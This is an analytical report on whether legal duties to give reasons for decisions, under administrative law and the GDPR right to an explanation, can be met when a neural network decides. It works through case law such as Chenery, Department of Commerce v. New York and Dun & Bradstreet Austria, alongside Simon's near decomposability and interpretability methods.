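# Do legal duties to give reasons presuppose modular systems that neural networks lack?

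## What would it mean for legal reasons to presuppose a modular system?

Many legal systems require decision-makers to give reasons to the people affected. A public body that refuses a permit or a benefit usually owes the applicant its reasons, European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and lenders in the United States must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Some organisations under these duties now decide with the help of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. This has raised doubts about whether they can comply, because a reason identifies one consideration among several, and a neural network may have no separate part that corresponds to any of them.

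### One refusal, three answers

Suppose a public development bank refuses a shopkeeper a loan. The bank's rules bar any loan whose repayments would take more than two-fifths of the borrower's income, and hers would take half. The officer who handled her file never worked out that ratio. He saw a missed payment from the year before, stopped reading and refused her. If there had been no missed payment, he would have read on, worked out the ratio and refused her anyway. If she had named a guarantor, her file would have gone to an officer at another desk, who would have approved it.

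People call three different facts "the reason" the bank refused her. The repayment rule justifies the refusal. The officer acted on the missed payment. She also lacked a guarantor, and having one would have reversed the outcome.

Philosophers of action draw nearly the same lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations in light of which someone acts. Some reasons explain an action without doing either. Its example is a Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be her motivating reason. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The case for the tax would be just as good, but it would be wrong to say she acted to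 reduce obesity. Explanatory reasons are a wider class than the outcome-reversing factor in the shopkeeper's case, but the narrower kind is more practical because anyone who can rerun the decision with changed facts can test for it.

If the bank's letter to the shopkeeper cites the repayment rule, it gives a sound justification for the decision but a false account of how the bank reached it. This is a post hoc rationalisation, a justification that someone produces after a decision but that was not the decider's reason for making it.

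### What a neural network computes

Now let the bank replace the officer with a neural network. The network receives the application as a list of numbers, its inputs: income, debts, missed payments and so on. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. For a single unit with n inputs,

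a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Each later layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer outputs a score that the bank compares with a threshold.

Programmers choose the number of layers and units, how they connect, and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, of which a large network has billions. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, stress that the structure worth explaining emerges in training, and that how the network gets from inputs to outputs often remains unknown. The bank's engineers can print out every weight, but they have no description of the network at a level where they could say that a given part checks the debts.

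One way to look for such a description is ablation. A researcher disables part of the network, for instance by setting one unit's activation to zero, and reruns the same cases to see what changes. The logic predates computing, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, describe inhibiting a component and observing the effect on the whole as an ordinary experimental procedure in the life sciences. If disabling a unit stops the bank's network from responding to missed payments but doesn't change how it handles income and debts, the unit begins to look like a component with a specific function.

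### Parts that do distinct work

A system is modular when each internal part has a distinct function, so that disabling one part impairs its function and spares the others. Herbert Simon's classic paper *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a closely related property, near decomposability.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has its own temperature. After several hours, temperatures within each room are almost equal, but the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. A square table of the heat flow rates between each pair of cubicles, with cubicles of the same room listed together, has all its large numbers in blocks along the diagonal. Every number outside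 the blocks is below some small bound ε. A system with such a table is nearly decomposable. As a result, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track how the rooms affect each other.

Simon wrote that "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems have this property, and how few depends on how small we require ε to be. He nevertheless thought nature was full of them, and used a story about two watchmakers to explain why. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption with each part added, the second watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Complex things that had to evolve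 by stages should therefore mostly be modular. This may not carry over to neural networks, since training does not assemble a network from finished pieces. Simon also recognized that if some important complex systems lacked this structure, they might to a considerable extent escape our understanding, because we would have to track the interactions of all their elementary parts at once.

His two results are about change over time, and a network that computes its score in a single pass has no equivalent of the hours and days. Such a network can still have the pattern in the table, with strong connections inside groups and weak ones between them.

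Scientists who expect a system to have this pattern study it by decomposition and localisation. Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* describes decomposition as distinguishing a system's functions and its structures, and localisation as assigning particular functions to particular structures. Cell biologists, for example, split respiration into three main operations and placed glycolysis in the cytoplasm, the citric acid cycle in the inner part of the mitochondrion, and the final energy-yielding steps in the folds of its inner membrane. A useful decomposition must yield parts whose operations help explain the system. Bechtel and Abrahamsen note that dicing a cell into cubes would not do this.

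The units of a neural network may resemble those cubes. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies decomposition and localisation to deep networks and finds that studying a single unit in isolation seldom reveals what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, treat the choice of parts as an open problem and doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They regard a division into parts as a tool that can be better or worse for a given purpose.

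### Additivity is a different property

A score is additive when it equals a sum of separate contributions, one for each input:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ).

Additivity depends only on which outputs a system gives for which inputs, while modularity depends on how the system produces those outputs. The two are easy to confuse because the old-fashioned credit scorecard, with so many points for income and so many for a clean record, has both. A system can have one without the other, as two very small examples show.

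Suppose the bank approves an application only if it passes an income test and a debt test. One component checks income, another checks debts, and a third, an AND gate, approves when both report a pass. The parts are clearly separate, because if the income checker jammed and always reported a pass, the debt checker would work exactly as before. But the output is not additive. If 1 stands for a pass or an approval and 0 for a fail or a refusal, passing the income test raises the output from 0 to 1 for an applicant who passes the debt test, and does nothing for an applicant who fails it. In a sum, income would have to contribute the same amount for both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), simple sums are characteristic of a mere aggregate, whereas the parts of a mechanism interact to do something that none of them can do alone.

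The opposite case is a score that gives income x₁ a weight of 3 and savings x₂ a weight of 1, so that s = 3x₁ + x₂. Nothing could be more additive. Let a network compute it through two hidden units, without the cut-off at zero:

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

h₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

s = 2√2·h₁ − √2·h₂

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives 3x₁ + x₂ again. The hidden layer holds the original pair of numbers rotated through 45 degrees. Ablating h₁ changes the score to x₁ − x₂, so income counts for a third of what it did and savings count against the applicant. Ablating h₂ changes the score to 2x₁ + 2x₂. Each unit mixes income and savings, so disabling either one changes the weight of both.

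In this example, however, the combination (h₁ − h₂)/√2 equals x₁ exactly, so a researcher who erases that combination and leaves the rest of the hidden layer alone removes only income. The separable parts are directions in the hidden layer, not units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces a method of searching for such parts. It learns a rotation that aligns separate subspaces of a network's hidden layer with the variables of a simpler algorithm. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to recurrent networks and transformers, citing the advantage that one can change a single variable without affecting other information. The method assumes that a suitable rotation exists and tests that assumption, which may turn out to be false. Still, the claim that a network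 has no separable parts is incomplete until someone specifies whether parts are units, groups of units or directions.

### The sceptical argument

Ramsey, Stich and Garon raised a version of this worry in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), which asked what would become of beliefs and desires if the mind turned out to be a certain kind of neural network. They argued that common sense treats beliefs as discrete states that have meanings and affect behaviour, a cluster of claims they called propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would have been enough to make her go to the office. According to common sense, there is a fact about which desire made her go that day. Similarly, the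 bank's officer had two sufficient grounds for refusal but acted on only one.

Ramsey and his colleagues argued only that if the relevant network models are right about us, there are no such discrete states. They expected some readers to conclude instead that the models are wrong, because beliefs plainly exist. That reply is not available for the bank's software, which is a neural network whatever anyone concludes about reasons. For the software, the argument challenges either the use of the network or the idea of a reason.

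Transferred to law, the argument has four premises.

1. The law requires reasons that are true of how the decider reached the decision.
2. Such reasons must credit the outcome to separate considerations.
3. That separation exists only if the system that decided has separable parts.
4. Neural networks lack such parts.

It follows that nobody can give legally adequate reasons for a neural network's decision. The bank could still recite its repayment rule, but that would be a rationalisation like the one in the officer's letter.

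Premise 1 requires a true account of what the decider acted on, so the argument does not apply to a legal duty that asks only for a good justification. In premise 2, "credit" might mean naming the considerations that mattered or giving each a share of the result. Only the second meaning requires additivity, and some philosophers deny that even ordinary reasons for action combine by simple addition. Premise 3 infers the structure of a thing from the form of its explanation, and philosophers dispute that inference for brains as well. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localisation. Premise 4 is an empirical claim, and the ambiguity about what counts as a part affects it too.

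This report tests premise 1 against the law on administrative reasons and automated decisions, and against evidence on how accurately officials and language models report their own reasons. It tests premise 2 against credit denial notices, premise 3 by asking whether an explanation can be accurate when behaviour does not decompose, and premise 4 against circuit analysis and measurements of modularity.

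## What does administrative law count as a reason?

The shopkeeper's bank is a public body, so its refusal falls under administrative law, the law on how public bodies use the powers that legislatures give them. Courts enforce this law through judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a decision was lawful but does not remake it. According to premise 1 of the sceptical argument, the law requires reasons that accurately describe how the decider reached the decision. Judges have often said something close to that, but they have also made rules that keep most claimants from finding out whether the reasons they received were accurate.

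### The ground the agency invoked

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a U.S. federal agency that denies a written application must usually send the applicant a brief statement of the grounds. Fuller explanations matter mostly when someone sues, and the basic rule about them comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

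A utility holding company was reorganising under the Commission's supervision. While the Commission considered successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its roughly 159,000 preferred shares, openly and at a fair price. The plan would have turned these shares into more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The Commission approved it only on condition that the managers give up the shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest. It said it was applying principles courts had already laid down for trustees and others in positions of trust.

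The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. By then the Commission's lawyers had a better argument. They argued that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that the Commission knew from long experience what this could lead to. Justice Frankfurter accepted that the Commission might have made a rule on that basis, but it had not, and he judged the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done". The case went back to the Commission.

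Justice Black, dissenting, correctly expected the Commission simply to reword its opinion. When the case returned in 1947, Justice Murphy noted that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time the Court upheld the order. The Court treated the second explanation as a new decision, for which the Commission had taken responsibility on the new ground. The explanation would look like a rationalisation if all that mattered in law was what had originally moved the commissioners.

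Courts are more lenient with other institutions. An appellate court affirms a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, and Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds other than those Congress stated. Frankfurter explained the difference by saying that some orders are valid only as an exercise of judgment that Congress gave to the agency alone. A court that supplied the missing judgment would be doing the agency's job. The *Chenery* rule therefore determines who must adopt a reason and when, and doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

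The same is true of the rule against post hoc rationalisation, which Justice Marshall applied in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Congress had allowed federal money for roads through public parks only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary of Transportation approved an expressway through a park in Memphis without giving findings. After local citizens sued, the government filed affidavits written for the lawsuit to show that the decision was supportable. Marshall dismissed them as post hoc rationalisations and told the lower court to review the full record that the Secretary had before him when he made the decision.

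Lawyers use the term "post hoc rationalisation" more broadly than philosophers do. Marshall said that the Secretary might still prepare formal findings, but warned that these too would be "to some extent" a post hoc rationalisation, which the court should view critically. He did not suggest that they would be false. The objection is to the timing and the temptation it creates. An agency that decides with a neural network could face the same objection if it commissions an explanation only after someone sues, even if the explanation is accurate. It avoids this objection if it generates the explanation and files it together with the decision.

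### Why courts rarely look behind it

*United States v. Morgan* (1941) was the U.S. Supreme Court's fourth decision in a dispute over the rates that market agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. At trial, the agencies' lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he studied the enormous record and what he discussed with his subordinates. The Court held that he should never have had to answer, because judges can't be questioned that way and officials deserve the same respect. It declined to trace "the precise course of the Secretary's reasoning" and found it enough that he had known about conditions at the market and weighed them.

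*Overton Park* allows two exceptions to this. A court may call officials to testify if they made no findings at the time, because there may be no other way to review what they did. When officials did make findings, the challenger must first make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

Courts examine the quality of the stated explanation. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, traces this duty back more than a century and singles out *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) as its famously demanding version. The road safety agency had cancelled a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Justice White, writing for the Court, asked for a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency fails this test if, for example, it relies on factors that Congress did not intend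 it to consider or ignores an important aspect of the problem. The road safety agency failed partly because it never explained why it had not required non-detachable belts. The Court did not consider the officials' private motives.

For decades, then, the Court demanded the agency's real grounds while accepting the agency's own account of them. These practices conflicted in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2019). The Secretary of Commerce wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. His only stated reason was that the Department of Justice had asked for better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court reviewed this explanation in the usual way and found the decision "reasonable and reasonably explained".

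It still rejected the explanation. The record was unusually detailed because the parties had agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. These showed that the Secretary began working on the question about a week after he took office, with no hint of an interest in voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted it and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office before anyone approached the Civil Rights Division. Commerce's own staff contributed heavily to the request that the Division eventually made. Chief Justice Roberts concluded that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and that accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of requiring agencies to give reasons.

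This case is the best American authority for premise 1, but it supports only a weak version. Roberts repeated that an agency may also have unstated reasons, including political ones. The stated reason apparently has to have played some part in the decision, but it need not have been the main one. Justice Thomas, who dissented on this point, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. He thought that pretext could matter, at most, where the stated rationale "did not factor at all into the decision", and that the record would almost never prove this.

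Suppose these rules applied to the shopkeeper. The bank's letter cites the repayment rule, but the officer never worked out the ratio. If the shopkeeper could prove this, she would have a good argument, since the only stated reason played no part in the refusal. But a court would not let her lawyer question the officer unless she already had strong evidence of bad faith. And if she won, the case would go back to the bank, which could work out the ratio and refuse her again, as the Commission did in *Chenery*.

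A neural network might make her case easier to prove. The Court's reasons in *Morgan* concern the independence of officials, and they do not obviously cover software. Rerunning the bank's program with a different repayment ratio does not intrude on anyone's deliberations. Courts might still refuse to order such tests, because they could treat the program as part of the official's own thinking.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) gives a historical explanation for why courts settled for so little. Judges could not keep up with expert agencies, so they asked for records and reasons instead of making a real check on the substance of decisions. Even when they reviewed substance, they often asked whether a decision was plausible rather than correct. On this account, the duty to give reasons is a workable substitute for a check courts could not make, and it would be odd to expect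 it to reveal exactly how an official's mind worked.

### The same question in Europe, Britain and Canada

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state their reasons. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the administration's duty to give reasons part of each person's right to good administration. The statement of reasons helps the people affected decide whether to sue, and it helps the court that would hear their case. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) reports that the statement need only set out the facts and legal considerations "having decisive importance for the decision" and does not have to answer every argument.

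EU judges separate whether an institution stated its reasons from whether those reasons were right. An institution that gives clear but mistaken reasons has complied with Article 296, so the claimant has to challenge the decision on its merits. If the stated reasons hid the real purpose, the claimant can allege misuse of powers, a ground of annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty. The claimant then needs objective and consistent evidence that the institution acted exclusively or mainly for a purpose other than the stated one. EU courts can therefore annul a decision whose stated reasons were adequate but false, though the standard of proof is high, as in the United States.

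English law has no general duty to give reasons, though statutes impose one in many fields. In *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), a planning inspector had allowed a Gypsy woman in poor health to keep her mobile home on protected land, and the council challenged the inspector's reasons. Lord Brown held that reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must let the reader understand why the case was decided as it was and what the inspector concluded on the "principal important controversial issues", but they need not mention every consideration. The reasons are meant for the parties, including disappointed developers who want to know whether a different application might succeed. A challenger must also show that inadequate reasons caused them substantial prejudice. The House of Lords found the inspector's reasons adequate.

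A decision letter could meet the legal tests for adequate reasons and still be untrue. English courts sometimes even refuse to accept evidence of the real reason. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a housing officer gave a homeless family one ground for refusing to house them, then swore in court that he had acted on a different one. The Court of Appeal would not let the council replace its stated ground with the one the officer said was real, and it quashed the decision. But a hidden purpose makes a decision unlawful if the purpose itself is unlawful. In *Porter v Magill* (2001), councillors sold council homes in marginal wards to win votes and defended this as housing policy. The policy might have been lawful if they had really adopted it for housing reasons.

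Canadian law puts more weight on the reasons themselves. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies, and an official cancelled his certificate of citizenship because his parents had been employees of a foreign government. In *Canada v Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada found the official's interpretation of the citizenship statute unreasonable. It said that where the law requires reasons, the outcome must be justifiable and the decision-maker must also justify it to the people it affects. The decision-maker must do this through a coherent chain of analysis that deals with their central arguments, and must explain more when more is at stake for them. A reviewing judge may not replace a flawed justification with a better one.

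Still, courts applying *Vavilov* review the reasons as written. If an official decided on a hunch and then wrote a careful, responsive analysis, the decision would probably survive review unless evidence of bad faith came out. In all these systems, a claimant who argues that an adequate reason is false has to prove it with evidence from outside the document, usually without access to the person who wrote it.

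### Does a decision need a mind?

Australian law comes closest to premise 1. The common law there imposes no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes do. In *Wingfoot Australia Partners v Kocak* (2013), which concerned a panel of doctors that had assessed an injured worker, the High Court held that the panel's statement must explain the "actual path of reasoning" by which it reached its opinion. Taken literally, this rules out a justification that the panel never used. The Court required enough detail to show whether the panel had made a legal error, which is much less than a full account of how each doctor came to a view.

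The Australian courts have also asked whether a decision requires thinking. In 2014 Mr Pintarich, who owed tax and interest, received a letter from the tax office saying that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000. He paid, but the office then told him that he still owed interest, because the official who had keyed information into a system for producing template letters had not meant to waive any. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges of the Full Federal Court sided with the office. They held that a decision normally needs both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward expression of it, and that nobody had reached the conclusion expressed in the letter. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies automated more of their work.

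If courts applied the majority's view to the bank's network, there might be no decision to give reasons for. Australian legislators often avoid this problem by providing that what a computer program does counts as the decision of the responsible official. Nothing in the ruling implies that the mental process must work in a particular way. A tax official whose thoughts were thoroughly entangled would have satisfied the majority, as long as the official reached a conclusion.

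Courts elsewhere have so far mostly looked for a human who takes responsibility. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant for a work permit objected to immigration officers' use of Chinook, a program that helps them process applications. The Federal Court answered that an officer had made the decision. It considered the use of artificial intelligence irrelevant because the question under *Vavilov* was whether the decision was fair and reasonable. In *Evans v HMRC* (2025), a British tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used Microsoft Copilot to summarise the papers in a dispute over documents. He had checked the summaries and used no AI for legal research, and he wrote that he had made the decision and was responsible for the text. He thought the case suited this approach because he could decide it without a hearing and did not have to judge anyone's honesty.

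Other judges were less careful. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors and later told the Senate that staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity in drafting them.

None of these examples involves software that both decides a case and produces the official reasons for it, with no human judgment in between. Such a case would be a harder test, and one may arise soon. Caputo cites a US government inventory that lists 3,611 uses of AI by federal agencies, 445 of them "high-impact".

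### When courts have to tell considerations apart

Several doctrines matter for premise 2 because they do require judges to separate one consideration from another. A decision is generally unlawful if the official considered something the statute rules out or ignored something it requires officials to consider. Judges also have to separate considerations when an official gives both a lawful and an unlawful ground, and when they apply the rule, found in many countries, that harmless errors can be overlooked. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to take "due account" of the rule of prejudicial error.

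*Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977) has the structure of the shopkeeper's case. A school board gave two grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract: he had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress, and he had made obscene gestures at students. The Constitution arguably protected the disclosure but certainly not the gestures. The Supreme Court held that the teacher must first show that protected conduct was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the protected conduct.

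Other courts ask much the same question. An English court must usually refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. In *LPDT v Minister for Immigration* (2024), the High Court of Australia asked whether there was a realistic possibility of a different decision without the error.

Write D(A) for the decision that a public body reaches on a set of considerations A, and u for an unlawful one. These tests then ask whether

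D(A) = D(A without u).

If the two are equal, the error made no difference to the result. A court needs to know only whether the outcome would change, so it never has to say what fraction of the decision u contributed. This comparison also works for the income and debt tests joined by an AND gate, which no additive score can represent. An applicant who passes the debt test but fails the income test would have succeeded without the income test, so the income test made the difference.

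Redundant grounds are harder to handle. Suppose the shopkeeper was born abroad and once complained about a cashier, and the bank would refuse her on either ground alone. Both grounds are unlawful. If a court removes one at a time, the refusal stands each time and both errors look harmless. The court therefore has to compare the actual decision with one in which both grounds are removed, but that comparison does not require the bank to store the two grounds in separate places.

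Some judges do speak as if the grounds for a decision must be separable. In *R v Broadcasting Complaints Commission, ex parte Owen* (1985), Lord Justice May said that a decision with one bad reason could stand if the reasons "can clearly be disentangled" and the body would have reached the same decision on the good ones. In *Syracuse Peace Council v. FCC* (1989), US broadcasting regulators had dropped the "fairness doctrine", a duty on broadcasters to air opposing views, partly because they thought it was unconstitutional and partly because they thought it was bad policy. Their explanation mixed the two grounds. The appeals court upheld the change because it was satisfied that the regulators would have acted on the policy ground alone. It separated the grounds by asking what the regulators would have done, without any theory of how they had combined them.

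When nobody can tell whether a decision would have been the same without the unlawful ground, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. In *Mt. Healthy*, the board had to show that the result would have been the same. A public body whose lawful and unlawful grounds are inseparable may therefore lose. This matters for the sceptical argument because entangled reasons would make some decisions by neural networks unlawful without making the legal test meaningless.

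The harmless-error rule is also in tension with *Chenery*, because a judge who works out what an agency would have decided comes close to making the decision for it. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration had told e-cigarette makers that marketing plans would be critical to their applications, then refused the applications without reading the plans. It argued that it would have refused them even if it had read the plans. The Supreme Court discussed how the two rules fit together and sent the question of harmlessness back to the lower court.

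With people, all of this involves guessing about a decision nobody made. With the bank's network, an engineer can change the number of missed payments and run the case again. This works well if the forbidden consideration is one of the inputs, but badly if the network has learned to infer it. A network that never receives the applicant's country of birth may still infer it from her name, address and employment history, and no single input can then be changed to remove it. To find out what the network would have done without that consideration, someone may have to locate and erase it inside the network. Premise 3 has real force in cases like this, but very little in many ordinary disputes about an irrelevant fact on a form.

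### What the duty is for

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) ask in *The Case Against Explainability* what legal reason-giving achieves and whether tools that explain AI systems to the people affected can achieve it too. They use "reason-giving" for both explanations and justifications, so their argument does not depend on premise 1.

They find four purposes for giving reasons. Having to give reasons makes officials decide more carefully. It supports due process by helping people contest decisions. It acknowledges the human agency of both sides, since the official acts for reasons and the citizen is owed them. It also strengthens the decision-maker's authority, because people more readily accept a decision that comes with reasons. They think the tools largely fail at the first two purposes, and they doubt that a machine's explanation can acknowledge anyone's agency. They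 think the tools do strengthen authority, perhaps too much. They cite research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification, and they worry that fluent language models will win trust for decisions that don't deserve it.

Their argument about careful decisions seems too quick, because the duty falls on the agency. An algorithm does not care about its reputation, as they say, but the agency's staff choose the system, test it and sign the letters. If courts quash refusals whose stated grounds don't hold up, the staff have a motive to choose a system whose grounds they can state. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues concede a possible effect on designers and others around a model. They call it "probably diminished" but offer no evidence on its size.

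Their point about contesting decisions is harder to answer. They argue that the tools produce charts that give experts clues but that most people cannot read. An agency could hire someone to turn the charts into sentences, and the legal standards for such sentences are modest, as the EU rule about considerations of decisive importance shows. But the sentences also have to be about something that affected the decision. The shopkeeper's letter cited the repayment rule and would meet Lord Brown's standard. Yet she could spend months collecting documents to prove that her repayments would take only a third of her income, apply again, and the same officer could still refuse her over the missed payment.

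## What does the right to an explanation of an automated decision require?

If the shopkeeper's bank is in the European Union and replaces its officer with a neural network, data protection law also applies to the refusal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers private companies and most public bodies. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

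Article 22 does not mention explanations. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a regulation but create no duties of their own.

This drafting started a long argument. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR gave people a right to at most general information about how a system works, not to an explanation of a particular decision. Selbst and Powles replied that information about the logic is only meaningful if it helps people use their other rights. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) notes that France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to an explanation into national law. In February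 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that the right exists.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union heard the case of a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough.

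CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets exempted it from telling her more. It had already sent her a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court found this insufficient, because it did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The judgment became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so. The City thought the company had done enough, even though the company had sent her nothing more since the judgment.

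CK sued again. The Vienna court that heard the case noticed that, according to the information CK had received, she had very good credit, but according to the profile behind the operator's refusal, she could not pay even 10 euros a month. The court concluded that there were clear signs that the company's account was untrue.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company should disclose. The expert wanted CK to have the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to show her other people's results. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour's (2024) advisory opinion for the judges, gives the number as at least 25 comparable profiles, including names. The Vienna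 court then asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

The Court of Justice began by comparing translations of Article 15(1)(h). The word used for "meaningful" means roughly "useful" in the Dutch version and "relevant" in the Romanian, while the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The Court decided that the term covers all these meanings. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version a word for principles. The Court combined the two and held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result.

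The Court then said that the explanation must let the person understand which of their personal data the system used. A complex formula on its own is not concise and intelligible enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The company must explain the operations even if they are complex. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court said, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

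The Court also addressed the contradiction between the two scores. If CK had never received the profile that the operator used, she could ask for it under her ordinary right to see her data. But the company also had to explain how it had produced that profile and why it differed from the one it had described to her.

### What "actually applied" demands of a network

Under Article 15(1)(h), premise 1 holds in a stronger form than most courts accept in administrative law. The organisation must give a true account from the start, and it breaches that duty if it describes a procedure it did not use, even if that procedure would have been reasonable.

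The result is different for premise 2. The expert's list reads like a description of a scorecard. A neural network has a formula, made up of all its weights, but no table that assigns a value to each factor separately. Sending the shopkeeper that formula would be pointless. The Court of Justice asked for relevant information in a form that people can understand, and left the Vienna court to decide what that meant for CK. If the Court of Justice had instead made the expert's list the legal minimum, EU law might have required explanations that only scorecards and similar systems can supply.

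Nothing in the facts required anyone to look inside the system either. Take equal weighting literally, so that a score s is the average of k factor values:

s = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)/k.

If a company says it scores people by averaging a set of values, a person whose values are all good must get a good score. If the company gives that person a terrible score, its account is false, and anyone with the values and the score can see that. The same test works on a neural network, whatever its internal structure.

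Passing the test is not always enough, though. Suppose the bank's engineers train a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate their network, and it gives the same answer for 95 applications in 100. If the shopkeeper's application is one of the other five, the tree's account of her refusal fails as equal weighting did. If hers is one of the 95, the tree gives the right result, but the bank never applied the tree, so a literal reading of "actually applied" rules it out. The bank would probably reply that the tree is a simplified description of the network and that any concise explanation must simplify. That reply is reasonable if the network responds to the same facts in the same way as the tree for applicants like her, which the engineers would have to test. The Court did not have to decide how closely a simplified account must match the network.

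The bank avoids this difficulty if it reruns the network itself with changed data. If it then tells her that the network would have approved her with a repayment ratio of 38 per cent and everything else the same, it is describing what the actual system does. That statement can be true even if no separate part of the network handles the repayment ratio. In the earlier example, the score 3x₁ + x₂ came from two hidden units that each mixed income and savings. Another network could compute the same score with one unit for income and one for savings. Both would respond identically to every change in the inputs, so the bank could truthfully send the same letter about either. Such statements have limits, especially when several grounds for refusal overlap, but those limits don't come from a lack of modularity.

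The Court said that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved" as well as of the result. The judges probably did not mean "mechanism" in the sense used by philosophers of science, for whom explaining a mechanism means describing parts and how they interact. That sense would give the sceptic a stronger argument, but two paragraphs later in the judgment they rejected a detailed account of all the steps. Under the guidance they relied on, organisations should give "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in reaching the decision.

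The requirement to explain "principles" is harder to meet. A statement about how one applicant could have got a different result is not a principle, because it isn't general. A network might treat a missed payment one way for a young applicant with savings and another way for an older applicant without savings, and differ again across thousands of other combinations. No short general statement about missed payments would then be true, and the bank would struggle to comply, because it isn't allowed to use complexity as an excuse.

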